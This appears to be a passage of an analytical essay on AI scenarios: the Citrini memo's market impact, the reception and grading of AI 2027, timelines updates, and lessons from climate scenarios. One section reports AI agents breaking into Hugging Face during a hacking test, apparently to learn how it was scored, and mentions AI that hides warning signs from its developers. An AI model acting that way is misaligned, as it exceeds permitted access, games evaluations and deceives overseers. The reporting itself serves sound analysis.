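| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | Investors feared a new Anthropic security tool |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | No | Snow and wind cancelled thousands of flights |

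The published figures differ. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* reports that DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms Blackstone and KKR, all named in the memo, each fell more than 8 percent, and that only 27 percent of stocks rose.

IBM's shares had their worst day since October 2000, and several articles about Citrini Research's memo list the fall among the memo's effects. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) instead attributes it to a blog post Anthropic published that Monday, claiming that its Claude Code tool could do much of the work of modernising COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still run on IBM machines. The memo doesn't discuss IBM.

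Investors also had bad news about trade. On Friday the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and he announced a replacement tariff of 10 percent, which he raised to 15 percent on Saturday. On Monday, Nohshad Shah (2026) of the trading firm Citadel Securities, who is not the memo's co-author, wrote in *Risks…But Not On the Cyclical Outlook* that markets had good reason to be nervous. He cited the growing risk of war between the United States and Iran, pressure on software shares from AI, and early signs of stress in lending.

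Journalists gave very different explanations for the Dow's fall. Zahn (2026) emphasised trade in his ABC News report, *Dow closes down more than 800 points after Trump ratchets up tariffs*, and the Associated Press report never mentions Citrini Research. Edwards, writing for Fortune, named both the tariffs and the Citrini memo as causes. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*, wrote that the memo had spooked investors and sent the Dow down 822 points, attributing the whole fall to it.

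Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* relays a CNBC report that people on Wall Street trading floors cited the memo as a factor. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". But traders can be wrong about why prices moved, and people enjoy repeating a story about a blog post that frightened Wall Street more than one about tariff law.

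The market had also been falling on fears about AI before the memo was published. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 lost 1.6 percent on 12 February as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. That was a bigger drop than the one on 23 February. The Financial Times, which Edwards quotes, concluded that investors in an expensive market were looking for an excuse to sell.

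### Can anyone separate the memo from the tariffs?

Economists try to isolate the effect of news with an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the whole market, then subtract that movement from what the share did on the day. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. If American Express had an α of about zero and a β of 1.2 (an invented figure), the market's 1 percent fall would have lowered its shares by about 1.2 percent. They fell 7.9 percent, so the abnormal return, the part the market's fall doesn't explain, would be about −6.7 percent.

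The falls in card and delivery shares are better evidence of the memo's influence than the fall in the S&P 500. Citrini Research had just described in detail how AI would ruin card companies, and tariffs don't obviously threaten those companies more than manufacturers or retailers. It is still unclear how much of the falls the memo caused, because investors had already spent weeks looking for the next industry that AI might disrupt.

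Trump announced the 15 percent tariff on Saturday, and Citrini Research published its scenario on Sunday. The stock exchange was closed both days, so investors reacted to the two events together on Monday morning, and even minute-by-minute prices couldn't cleanly separate their effects.

Nobody appears to have published an event study of the memo. The closest is *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of several AI announcements, including one it dates to 24 February. Over the three trading days from 23 to 25 February, companies that provide services for older computer systems averaged a cumulative abnormal return of about −6.4 percent. That window includes both the Monday of the memo and Anthropic's COBOL post, which bears directly on these companies. The result supports the view that investors were distinguishing between business models, but gives little evidence of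 which news moved them.

Alap Shah told Bloomberg that he had expected a small reaction and that the actual one was "definitely larger than we expected". His surprise is believable, since almost none of the thousands of research notes published each year make headlines. The memo probably contributed to the losses of the companies it named. How much it contributed to the index's 1 percent fall is unknown, because there was so much other news that day.

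### The economic argument

The memo's loop needs each round of layoffs to cause another that is at least as large. Suppose that every dollar of lost wages leads, through lower spending and more automation, to a further k dollars of lost wages. If k is less than 1, the total loss is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

A dollar of lost wages eventually becomes two dollars if k is 0.5, and ten if k is 0.9. Even the second case, though a terrible recession, would end. Citrini Research describes a loop with "no natural brake", which requires k to be 1 or more for as long as the crisis lasts.

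On 24 February, Citadel Securities published *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight (2026). In effect, he gives reasons to think that k is well below 1. When companies save money on wages, their owners spend it, reinvest it or pay tax on it. Cheaper production also lowers prices, so people who still have jobs can buy more. Flight argues that the memo would be right only if labour income collapsed and the owners of capital spent none of their gains.

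*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his argument that computing power would limit how many office workers AI replaces. Replacing them on this scale would take vastly more computing power than is used today. Demand would push up its price, and once AI cost more than a person for a given task, companies would keep the person. Citrini Research assumes the opposite, that an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the work of a product manager on $180,000 a year. Much of the dispute depends on which of them is right about the cost of AI.

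Flight's evidence about current employment is less damaging to the memo. He points out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before, and that surveys showed stable daily use of generative AI at work. But in the memo, software job advertisements don't fall sharply until November and December 2026. Healthy figures in February can only refute the claim that the collapse has already started, which the authors explicitly denied.

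For two centuries new technology has created more jobs than it destroyed, and Flight recalls John Maynard Keynes's mistaken prediction in 1930 of a 15-hour working week. Citrini Research accepts this record but argues that it doesn't apply to a general AI, which could also do the new jobs, while every new job until now needed a person. No earlier machine had that ability, so the historical record can't settle the disagreement.

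Lichtenberg also mentions a less extreme possibility, an Engels' pause like the one in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it, thinks the United States and Britain have been in a similar pause since the early 1970s. This gives some support to the memo's claim that workers can miss out on growth, but none to the crash, because the economy kept growing during the original pause. In the memo, labour's share of American output falls by ten percentage points in four years, after falling by only eight in the previous fifty.

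The investor Michael Bloch (2026) replied with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, a memo with the same format and imaginary date, in which unemployment is 3.1 percent. Neither his story nor Citrini Research's is a forecast. But unlike the rebuttal, his memo gives people who have just read about the crash a rival story to work through, which may weaken the first story's influence on them.

As of October 2026, events haven't settled the argument. The memo puts the stock market's peak in this month, the recession in the first half of 2027 and 10.2 percent unemployment in June 2028. Shah's forecast of 5 percent fewer white-collar jobs runs until about August 2027.

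People are now betting on the scenario, which has turned it into a forecast that events can confirm or count against. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, prediction markets count it as having happened if at least three of five economic conditions occur before July 2028, such as unemployment above 10 percent or a fall of more than 30 percent in the S&P 500. If the markets require nothing else, a war or a banking crisis could meet these conditions without AI playing any part, and a bettor could win even if the memo's explanation was completely wrong.

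### The reception of AI 2027

*AI 2027* reached a much wider public than most research on AI. The New York Times covered it on the day it came out in April 2025, and a video version by 80,000 Hours has had millions of views. In May 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. His remark is good evidence that the scenario reached a senior politician, but not that it changed policy. In a speech in Paris two months before the scenario appeared, Vance had already warned against letting worries about safety hold AI back.

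The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared *AI 2027* to a thriller. The comparison fits its style and helps explain why people who would never open a technical report finished it. Readers caught up in a thriller can also pass over events they might have questioned in a list. But *AI 2027* was published with research to support its main assumptions, so anyone who wants to reject the forecast has to find mistakes in it.

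The year in AI 2027's web address caused the most trouble, because people couldn't tell from it whether 2027 was the most likely year or the median. Douthat's podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was titled "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", and people who knew only the title had little reason to suspect that Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably come after 2027.

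In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's website to prevent misunderstandings. They explained that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. By then they had also lengthened their timelines, so the public received two corrections at about the same time, one about what the authors had believed in April and one about how their beliefs had changed since.

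In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, newspapers conflated the year in its scenario "AI 2027" with the project's actual forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Someone who thought the original forecast was 2027 would think it had been pushed back much further than it had. The AI Futures Project replied that articles about its new timelines contained substantial errors.

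The headline also implied that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast for the destruction of humanity, but his estimates concern when AI will reach certain abilities. Whether AI with those abilities would kill people is a separate judgment. He could move his estimates back five years and be just as worried about what would follow. A later date might reduce the danger if people used the extra time to prepare.

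The year in the title *AI 2040* is when superintelligence would arrive under the delay the team recommends. Readers who remember *AI 2027* could easily make a similar mistake here and think the team had pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

### Scenarios that change what they describe

A scenario about people can affect what they do, and it is self-defeating if they take the warning seriously and prevent the outcome. After Citrini Research's memo appeared, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said that the ground was shifting and that his industry would have to adapt to shopping by AI agents, TRT Haber reported. If DoorDash adapts and survives, the memo's forecast for the company will have been wrong, perhaps partly because people there read it.

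Suppose a scenario describes a disaster that has a 30 percent chance of happening if governments do nothing, and publishing the scenario leads them to pass a law that reduces the chance to 10 percent. The disaster will then probably not happen. Critics will say the authors exaggerated, and the authors will say they helped prevent it. Neither side can use the outcome as proof, because the disaster probably wouldn't have happened without the law either.

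The memo could be self-fulfilling, meaning that it could help to bring about what it describes. In it, software companies cut staff and buy AI partly because their shares have fallen by 40 to 60 percent and their boards demand a response. Any story that makes investors sell software shares puts a little of the same pressure on real companies. But the effect on the whole economy must have been tiny. Edwards quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10 percent fall in share prices, lasting until the middle of the year, would reduce American growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point. In proportion, a 1 percent fall lasting as long would reduce it by about 0.05 points, and the memo caused only part of Monday's fall.

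The stakes are higher when governments read about an arms race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, criticises the idea that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is pursuing such a race, though it does want useful AI throughout its economy. If American leaders believe in the race anyway, they may drop safeguards and give up on cooperation. Chinese leaders could then reasonably conclude that they have to race too, which would make the American belief true.

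A simple game shows when this could happen. Two governments each choose to be cautious or to race, and these invented numbers show how much one of them values each result.

| | The rival is cautious | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We are cautious | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

Two rival governments would each do best if both were cautious, and worst if cautious alone. If p is the probability that the rival races, the expected value of caution is 4(1 − p) and that of racing is 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Racing is therefore the better choice when p is above one third. A government that puts p at 25 percent will be cautious. If a gripping scenario raises its estimate to 40 percent, it will race, and its rival will see this and race too.

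The usual reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the competition is real regardless of what anyone writes about it. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, long before *AI 2027*, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have worked hard to catch up. In the game, this reply means that racing while the rival is cautious is worth more than 3. If it is worth 5, racing is the better choice for every value of p, so stories about the rival's intentions don't change the decision.

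The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Countries can compete over chips, customers and military uses of AI without believing that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to that belief, which export controls and good Chinese models don't establish. It is also the belief most likely to raise the value of winning from 3 to 5, so a scenario could change the payoffs as well as each side's guess about the other.

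*AI 2027* could encourage a government either to race or to slow down. It presents China as a determined rival only months behind, which is a reason to race, but in its race ending AI kills the winners along with everyone else, so winning is worth very little. Vance had read the scenario, but when Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

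## What does it prove when part of a scenario comes true?

In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team found that events were moving at about two thirds of the speed the scenario describes. In November it calculated that, on one important measure, the world was five months ahead of the scenario. The newer result doesn't show which of the scenario's two endings is more likely, because both follow from the same opening. An accurate opening is better evidence against futures in which AI progress stalls.

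### Turning a story into claims

A grader first lists every statement in the scenario that events could contradict. In the story of the unstaffed grid, one such statement is that the company cuts the night shift. She then sets a criterion for each statement, deciding, for example, whether an engineer on call at home still counts as a night shift. She should do this before checking what happened, because afterwards she may be tempted to pick the criterion that gives the answer she expected.

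Events and quantities need different treatment. The company either cut the shift by a given date or it didn't. A quantity can move in the predicted direction at the wrong speed, so the grader can compare the two speeds:

pace = actual change / predicted change over the same period

If the AI system's share of switching orders rises in the story from 10 to 50 percent over two years, but in reality rises only to 30 percent, the pace is 20/40, or 0.5.

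Vague claims are easier to get right, so a grader who only counts hits will favour vague writers. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland admits that specific claims are harder to get right, but thinks they are worth making even when a particular one is unlikely. A grader should also ignore claims that were already true when the writer made them. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that their passage about the written rules developers train models to follow was already true when they wrote it.

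Authors who grade their own forecasts know what they meant, which helps when the wording is ambiguous, but they also have a reputation to protect. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. Then Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users encouraged, and users had partly encouraged this. Grading their own scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo call the incident a potential counterexample but don't decide whether the prediction failed. A hostile grader would probably have marked it wrong.

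Graders can limit this discretion by saying in advance what would change their verdicts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's essay, states what evidence would reverse each of its ratings. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

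Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The scenario describes each year from 2022 to 2026, and he wrote it in much the same way as the later *AI 2027*. Collier (2026) goes through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He expected excitement about chatbots to grow through 2023 and training runs to cost more than $100 million. He thought that by 2025 developers would care more about letting models work longer on an answer than about making them bigger. He described models writing notes to themselves, which researchers now call chain of thought, and groups of models checking one another's work, as many agent systems do today. He also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant.

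His biggest miss was on propaganda, where he expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to divide the internet until American liberals and conservatives used separate technology. He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used maths, coding and web research. He foresaw American limits on chip exports to China but put them in 2024, two years too late.

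The outside evaluation *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The evaluation prints the totals as 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

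This is an impressive record for such specific claims, but it is weaker than Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions. Five of the seven outright misses are in the last year graded, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before. The most alarming events in *AI 2027* also come at the end.

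The correct predictions are mostly about technology, with the export controls a partial exception, and the worst errors are about how people would use it. This is a reason for caution about *AI 2027*, whose endings depend as much on a committee vote and a treaty as on any technical result. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should raise her trust in the newer scenario, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He said *AI 2027* covers fewer years ahead but has to get more technological changes right.

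### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though the leading American companies turned out to be within about two months of one another instead of the predicted three to nine. Results for the quantitative predictions were more mixed.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
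| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

OpenAI was worth about $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The company took about six months to make a gain that the scenario predicted would take two, so its value rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

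Seven of the 15 predictions the team combined were about computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, the team averaged within each category first and then across categories. Depending on the kind of average, this gave a pace of 58 to 66 percent, which the team summarised as roughly 65 percent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given higher figures, a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because computing power was mostly on schedule.

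The choice of average affects the dates people take from the exercise. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 58 percent, superintelligence would arrive around January 2030, and at 84 percent, around July 2028. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

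Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to decide which version of their prediction to compare with actual progress. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, progress was 104 percent as fast as in a central run of their April 2025 model. But the graph they originally published mistakenly showed a faster curve, and progress was 66 percent as fast as that curve.

The speedup that AI gives to AI research scored worst, at 17 percent. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. It did so after a METR trial, published after the scenario, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The speedup at the end of 2025 then looked about the same as the one the scenario had started with. A forecaster can misjudge the starting level and still be right about the growth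 rate, but a single percentage doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

In July 2026 the team revised its overall figure to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the averaging. Part of the change came from dropping the mid-2025 test scores, where the story had been inaccurate, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, where it had been mostly accurate. The team had a reason to drop old predictions, but doing so makes the February and August figures hard to compare.

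Their biggest error by then was about public attention to AI, which had not grown as predicted in the survey they used. One team member later suggested that they should perhaps have left this category out, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. The argument is sensible, but he made it after seeing the score, and he noted that leaving the category out would have led to shorter timelines. The update also records an error about China, whose government doesn't appear to have merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story.

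### Timelines that moved both ways

The team's own forecasts changed several times over the same period.

| Period | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2025 | AGI | 2028 → 2030 | 2031 → 2035 |
| January to April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | Early 2032 → mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
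| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 → 2027 | Now 2027 |

The rows use different milestones, so they don't form a single series. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher can replace even the best human researchers.

In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) attributed the April change to faster progress in coding. He and Lifland had shortened their estimate of the doubling time for METR's task lengths from 5.5 months to about four. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he had also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. This second change is a judgement about what the trend has to reach, but it can move the date just as much as the first, which follows a measured trend.

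The November change was larger. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

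Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's forecasting model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent. If METR is right, the story predicted the speedup better than the model the team built later. But a result this unlikely under the model can also mean that the measurement is wrong.

Outsiders have little means of checking. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and no lasting acceleration. The faster trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.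 In a later post, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Three futures with equal odds

Suppose someone considers three futures equally likely: the race ending, the slowdown ending and a plateau in which AI progress stalls. She then learns that much of the shared opening has come true. She thinks there was a 70 percent chance of seeing this evidence if the world is heading for either ending, and a 20 percent chance if it is heading for a plateau. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the evidence and divides by the total:

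P(future | evidence) = P(evidence | future) × P(future) / P(evidence)

| Future | Before | Chance of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 33.3% | 0.7 | 0.233 | 44% |
| Slowdown | 33.3% | 0.7 | 0.233 | 44% |
| Plateau | 33.3% | 0.2 | 0.067 | 12% |

The three products add up to 0.533. A plateau has become much less likely, and the probability of the race ending has risen from 33 to 44 percent, so the reader has good reason to worry more. But she has learned nothing about which ending is more likely. If more evidence of this kind arrived every month, the probability of the race ending would approach 50 percent but never exceed it.

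The 44 percent also depends on there being only three futures. If she adds a fourth, in which AI progresses just as fast but leads to something neither ending describes, and starts each future at 25 percent, the same evidence raises the race ending to only about 30 percent. The fourth future rises to about 30 percent too.

People can disagree about how likely the evidence was in each possible world. Narayanan and Kapoor expected much the same near future as *AI 2027* describes, so they would give this evidence a higher chance in a slower world. METR's November estimate is more of a problem for them, because it suggests that AI has started to speed up its own development.

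### Which evidence would separate the endings?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident shows that AI agents can do serious harm that their developer did not intend, which is evidence against the view that such systems stay under control by default.

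The incident does little to show whether the race or the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is more likely. Both include a misaligned AI and warning signs that worry its developers, so a reader might think such an incident equally likely before either ending. The agents' apparent aim was also much narrower than Agent-4's aims in the scenario.

What people do next is more informative. Suppose a developer responds to an incident by locking down its best model until outside researchers have examined it. Our reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance of this if the world is heading for the race ending, 80 percent if it is heading for the slowdown and 50 percent if it is heading for a plateau. Her probabilities for the three outcomes would then move from 44, 44 and 12 percent to about 18, 70 and 12. A commenter on the August update thought that governments and AI company staff had taken the Hugging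 Face break-in seriously, while most of the public ignored it or dismissed it as hype. If so, that is only slight evidence for the slowdown, because being concerned is much easier than stopping.

Even a developer that stops might fail to fix the problem. In the race ending, the warning signs disappear because the AI has become more careful to hide them, so a quiet year after the 2026 incidents would fit either ending. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one reader noted that graders can check revenue and test scores but can't yet check whether a model is aligned. Better tools could change that. If researchers trained deception into some models and outside testers reliably found it, a clean result on a real system would be good evidence that the system was safe, but it would mean little if the testers kept missing the deception.

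### Scenario authors and forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and experienced forecasters, said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. This makes scenarios of fast progress look better by comparison. But a forecaster who always predicts faster progress than the panel will look good whenever progress is fast, even without any particular insight.

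Panels have also sometimes overestimated progress. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent at the end of the year, but it was 81 percent, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* also overestimated the test score and slightly underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that the overestimate shouldn't much change the views of forecasters as a group. It also found that people who expected AI to reach a very high general level before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores, so a panel's median combines quite different expectations.

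Forecasting panels usually give probabilities, which makes their forecasts easier to score than scenarios. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80 percent chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30 percent scores 0.49. A scenario gives no probability for most of its events, so when one doesn't happen, the writer may have been overconfident or may have included an unlikely detail for the sake of the plot.

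*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, five with a probability of about 80 percent and five with about 20 percent. If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true, four from the first group and one from the second. Deciding whether a prediction has come true can still require judgement. One prediction was that AI would play a game like Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, but it needed about 112,000 steps.

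Scenario authors could publish probabilities for their main events and answer the same questions as a panel of forecasters. After a few years, anyone could see whether writing the story had made the authors better at forecasting.

### The scenarios nobody remembers

People went back to "What 2026 Looks Like" because so much of it had come true. Suppose 200 people each publish a scenario with five independent claims, and every claim has a 50 percent chance of being right. About six will get all five right by luck (200/2⁵ = 6.25). Readers will hear about those six, and few will look up the other 194.

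*2025 in AI predictions* collects some claims that people would otherwise forget. One person gave a 60 percent chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. Another was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would reach AGI by the end of the year. Neither happened, but if either had, the person who predicted it might now have a reputation for foresight.

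Selection is less of a problem for *AI 2027*, because it was famous before anyone could know how its predictions would turn out, so no one can quietly drop it if they fail. Some of its critics have also publicly committed to predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a sceptic, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be improving itself in any meaningful way. METR's November estimate already counts against the second prediction, though the sceptic could fairly ask to see the redacted data first.

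## How should scenarios be used when their probabilities are disputed?

Climate scientists argued about this question long before AI researchers did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100, which modelling teams built from different assumptions about population, wealth and technology. By 2100, the world emits 30 billion tonnes of carbon a year in one prominent scenario and 5.2 billion in another. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* calls all 40 "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

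### Should experts give the odds?

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that people who use scenarios can't avoid judging how likely those scenarios are. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall has to take some futures more seriously than others. If the experts keep their opinions to themselves, officials will guess without the techniques that experts have for controlling known biases.

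Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that nobody can observe how often a social future occurs. Physicists can use past temperatures to estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but the 21st century happens only once, and its emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. A probability for such a future might look scientific but reflect little more than the opinions of whoever was asked. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarised both positions and left the matter open.

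Schneider's prediction about guessing came true almost at once. Wigley and Raper (2001) needed a probability for each emissions scenario to calculate a probable range for global warming. The IPCC had given none, so they treated 35 scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 percent chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C from 1990 to 2100.

Weighting scenarios equally makes the probability of each kind of future depend on how many versions of it were written, so the method is less neutral than it looks. Suppose 7 of 35 scenarios have very high emissions. Under equal weights, that kind of future has a 20 percent chance. If one team adds five more variations on it, the chance rises to 12 in 40, or 30 percent, even without new evidence about coal or oil.

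*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, found that many later users of the scenarios had assigned probabilities by counting scenarios or by spreading probability evenly across the whole range. The scenarios' developers had described their six main scenarios as "equally sound" and said this did not mean equally likely, but they gave no further guidance on what it meant.

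The same report answers most of the arguments against assigning probabilities to scenarios. One argument is that a detailed story has no clear boundaries. If a scenario features "high" economic growth, it is hard to tell which similar futures it covers, and so what its probability would refer to. Writers could still use looser terms such as "less likely" or "roughly equal". Another argument is that publishing a probability might change people's behaviour and so make the forecast wrong, but a scenario without a probability can have the same effect.

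Some people would let users judge how likely each scenario is. This works for a minister who can question the writers, but not for thousands of readers who have only the text. Others consider social futures unknowable, although demographers routinely publish probabilistic population projections. Experts who know less can give wider ranges, though these may be too wide to be useful.

*Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for assigning probabilities is strongest when a scenario's main output is a single number and weakest when it is a detailed story. The IPCC's developers saw their scenarios as stories, while most users wanted only the emissions figures, so they were partly arguing about different things. Explicit likelihoods are also more useful when the audience is larger and more varied.

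There are reasons both for and against attaching probabilities to *AI 2027*. It is a detailed story, which makes its probability hard to define. But most of its readers will never speak to its authors, and many remember one number from it, the year. A probability for each ending might be hard to defend, but its authors could easily print their probability of AGI by the end of 2027 beside the title.

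### The scenario that became "business as usual"

RCP8.5, a later climate scenario, is an example of a well-known future with no probability attached. The number in its name is the extra heating it assumes by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The scenario combines rapid population growth, slow income growth and modest improvements in energy efficiency.

Researchers chose RCP8.5 to represent the top tenth of the scenarios available in 2007. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so the choice didn't mean that the world had a 10 percent chance of reaching such heating. Even so, scientists and journalists had widely described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future that would follow if nothing changed, according to a summary by the Pacific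 Climate Impacts Consortium (2021).

Even Schneider, who wanted explicit probabilities, applied the phrase to the earlier fossil-intensive scenario in the 2009 article *The worst-case scenario*. The phrase can mean "what happens without new climate policy" or "what will probably happen", and a reader can easily move from one meaning to the other.

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

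Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended the climate scenario RCP8.5 as "neither problematic nor misleading", having found that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions so far. But some newer scenarios with much lower emissions later in the century matched the recent record better, so RCP8.5's agreement with the first fifteen years was little evidence of its accuracy over the last fifty. The same problem applies to AI scenarios that begin alike but end differently.

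The climate scientist Michael Mann worried about how people would use the correction. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), he complained that a Wall Street Journal opinion piece had used an earlier version of the argument to dismiss the need to cut emissions rapidly. His colleague Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought doing so was "just not very substantive".

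In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) published the scenarios that climate modellers will use next. They left out RCP8.5's successor because they considered that such high emissions had become implausible, partly because of trends in renewable energy costs. Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that President Trump reacted by posting that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

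People first mistook a high-end scenario for a forecast, then mistook its retirement for proof that the forecast had failed. A future that was plausible in 2007 can be implausible in 2026 because technology and policy have changed. Schmidt may be right that the label alone is a small matter, but many people seem to have known the scenario only by its label.

Retiring the old highest scenario also doesn't rule out severe warming. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, the new highest scenario has lower emissions, but warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate will respond. Anyone using a scenario therefore needs to estimate both how likely it is and how likely harm is if it occurs, since a higher estimate of one can offset a lower estimate of the other.

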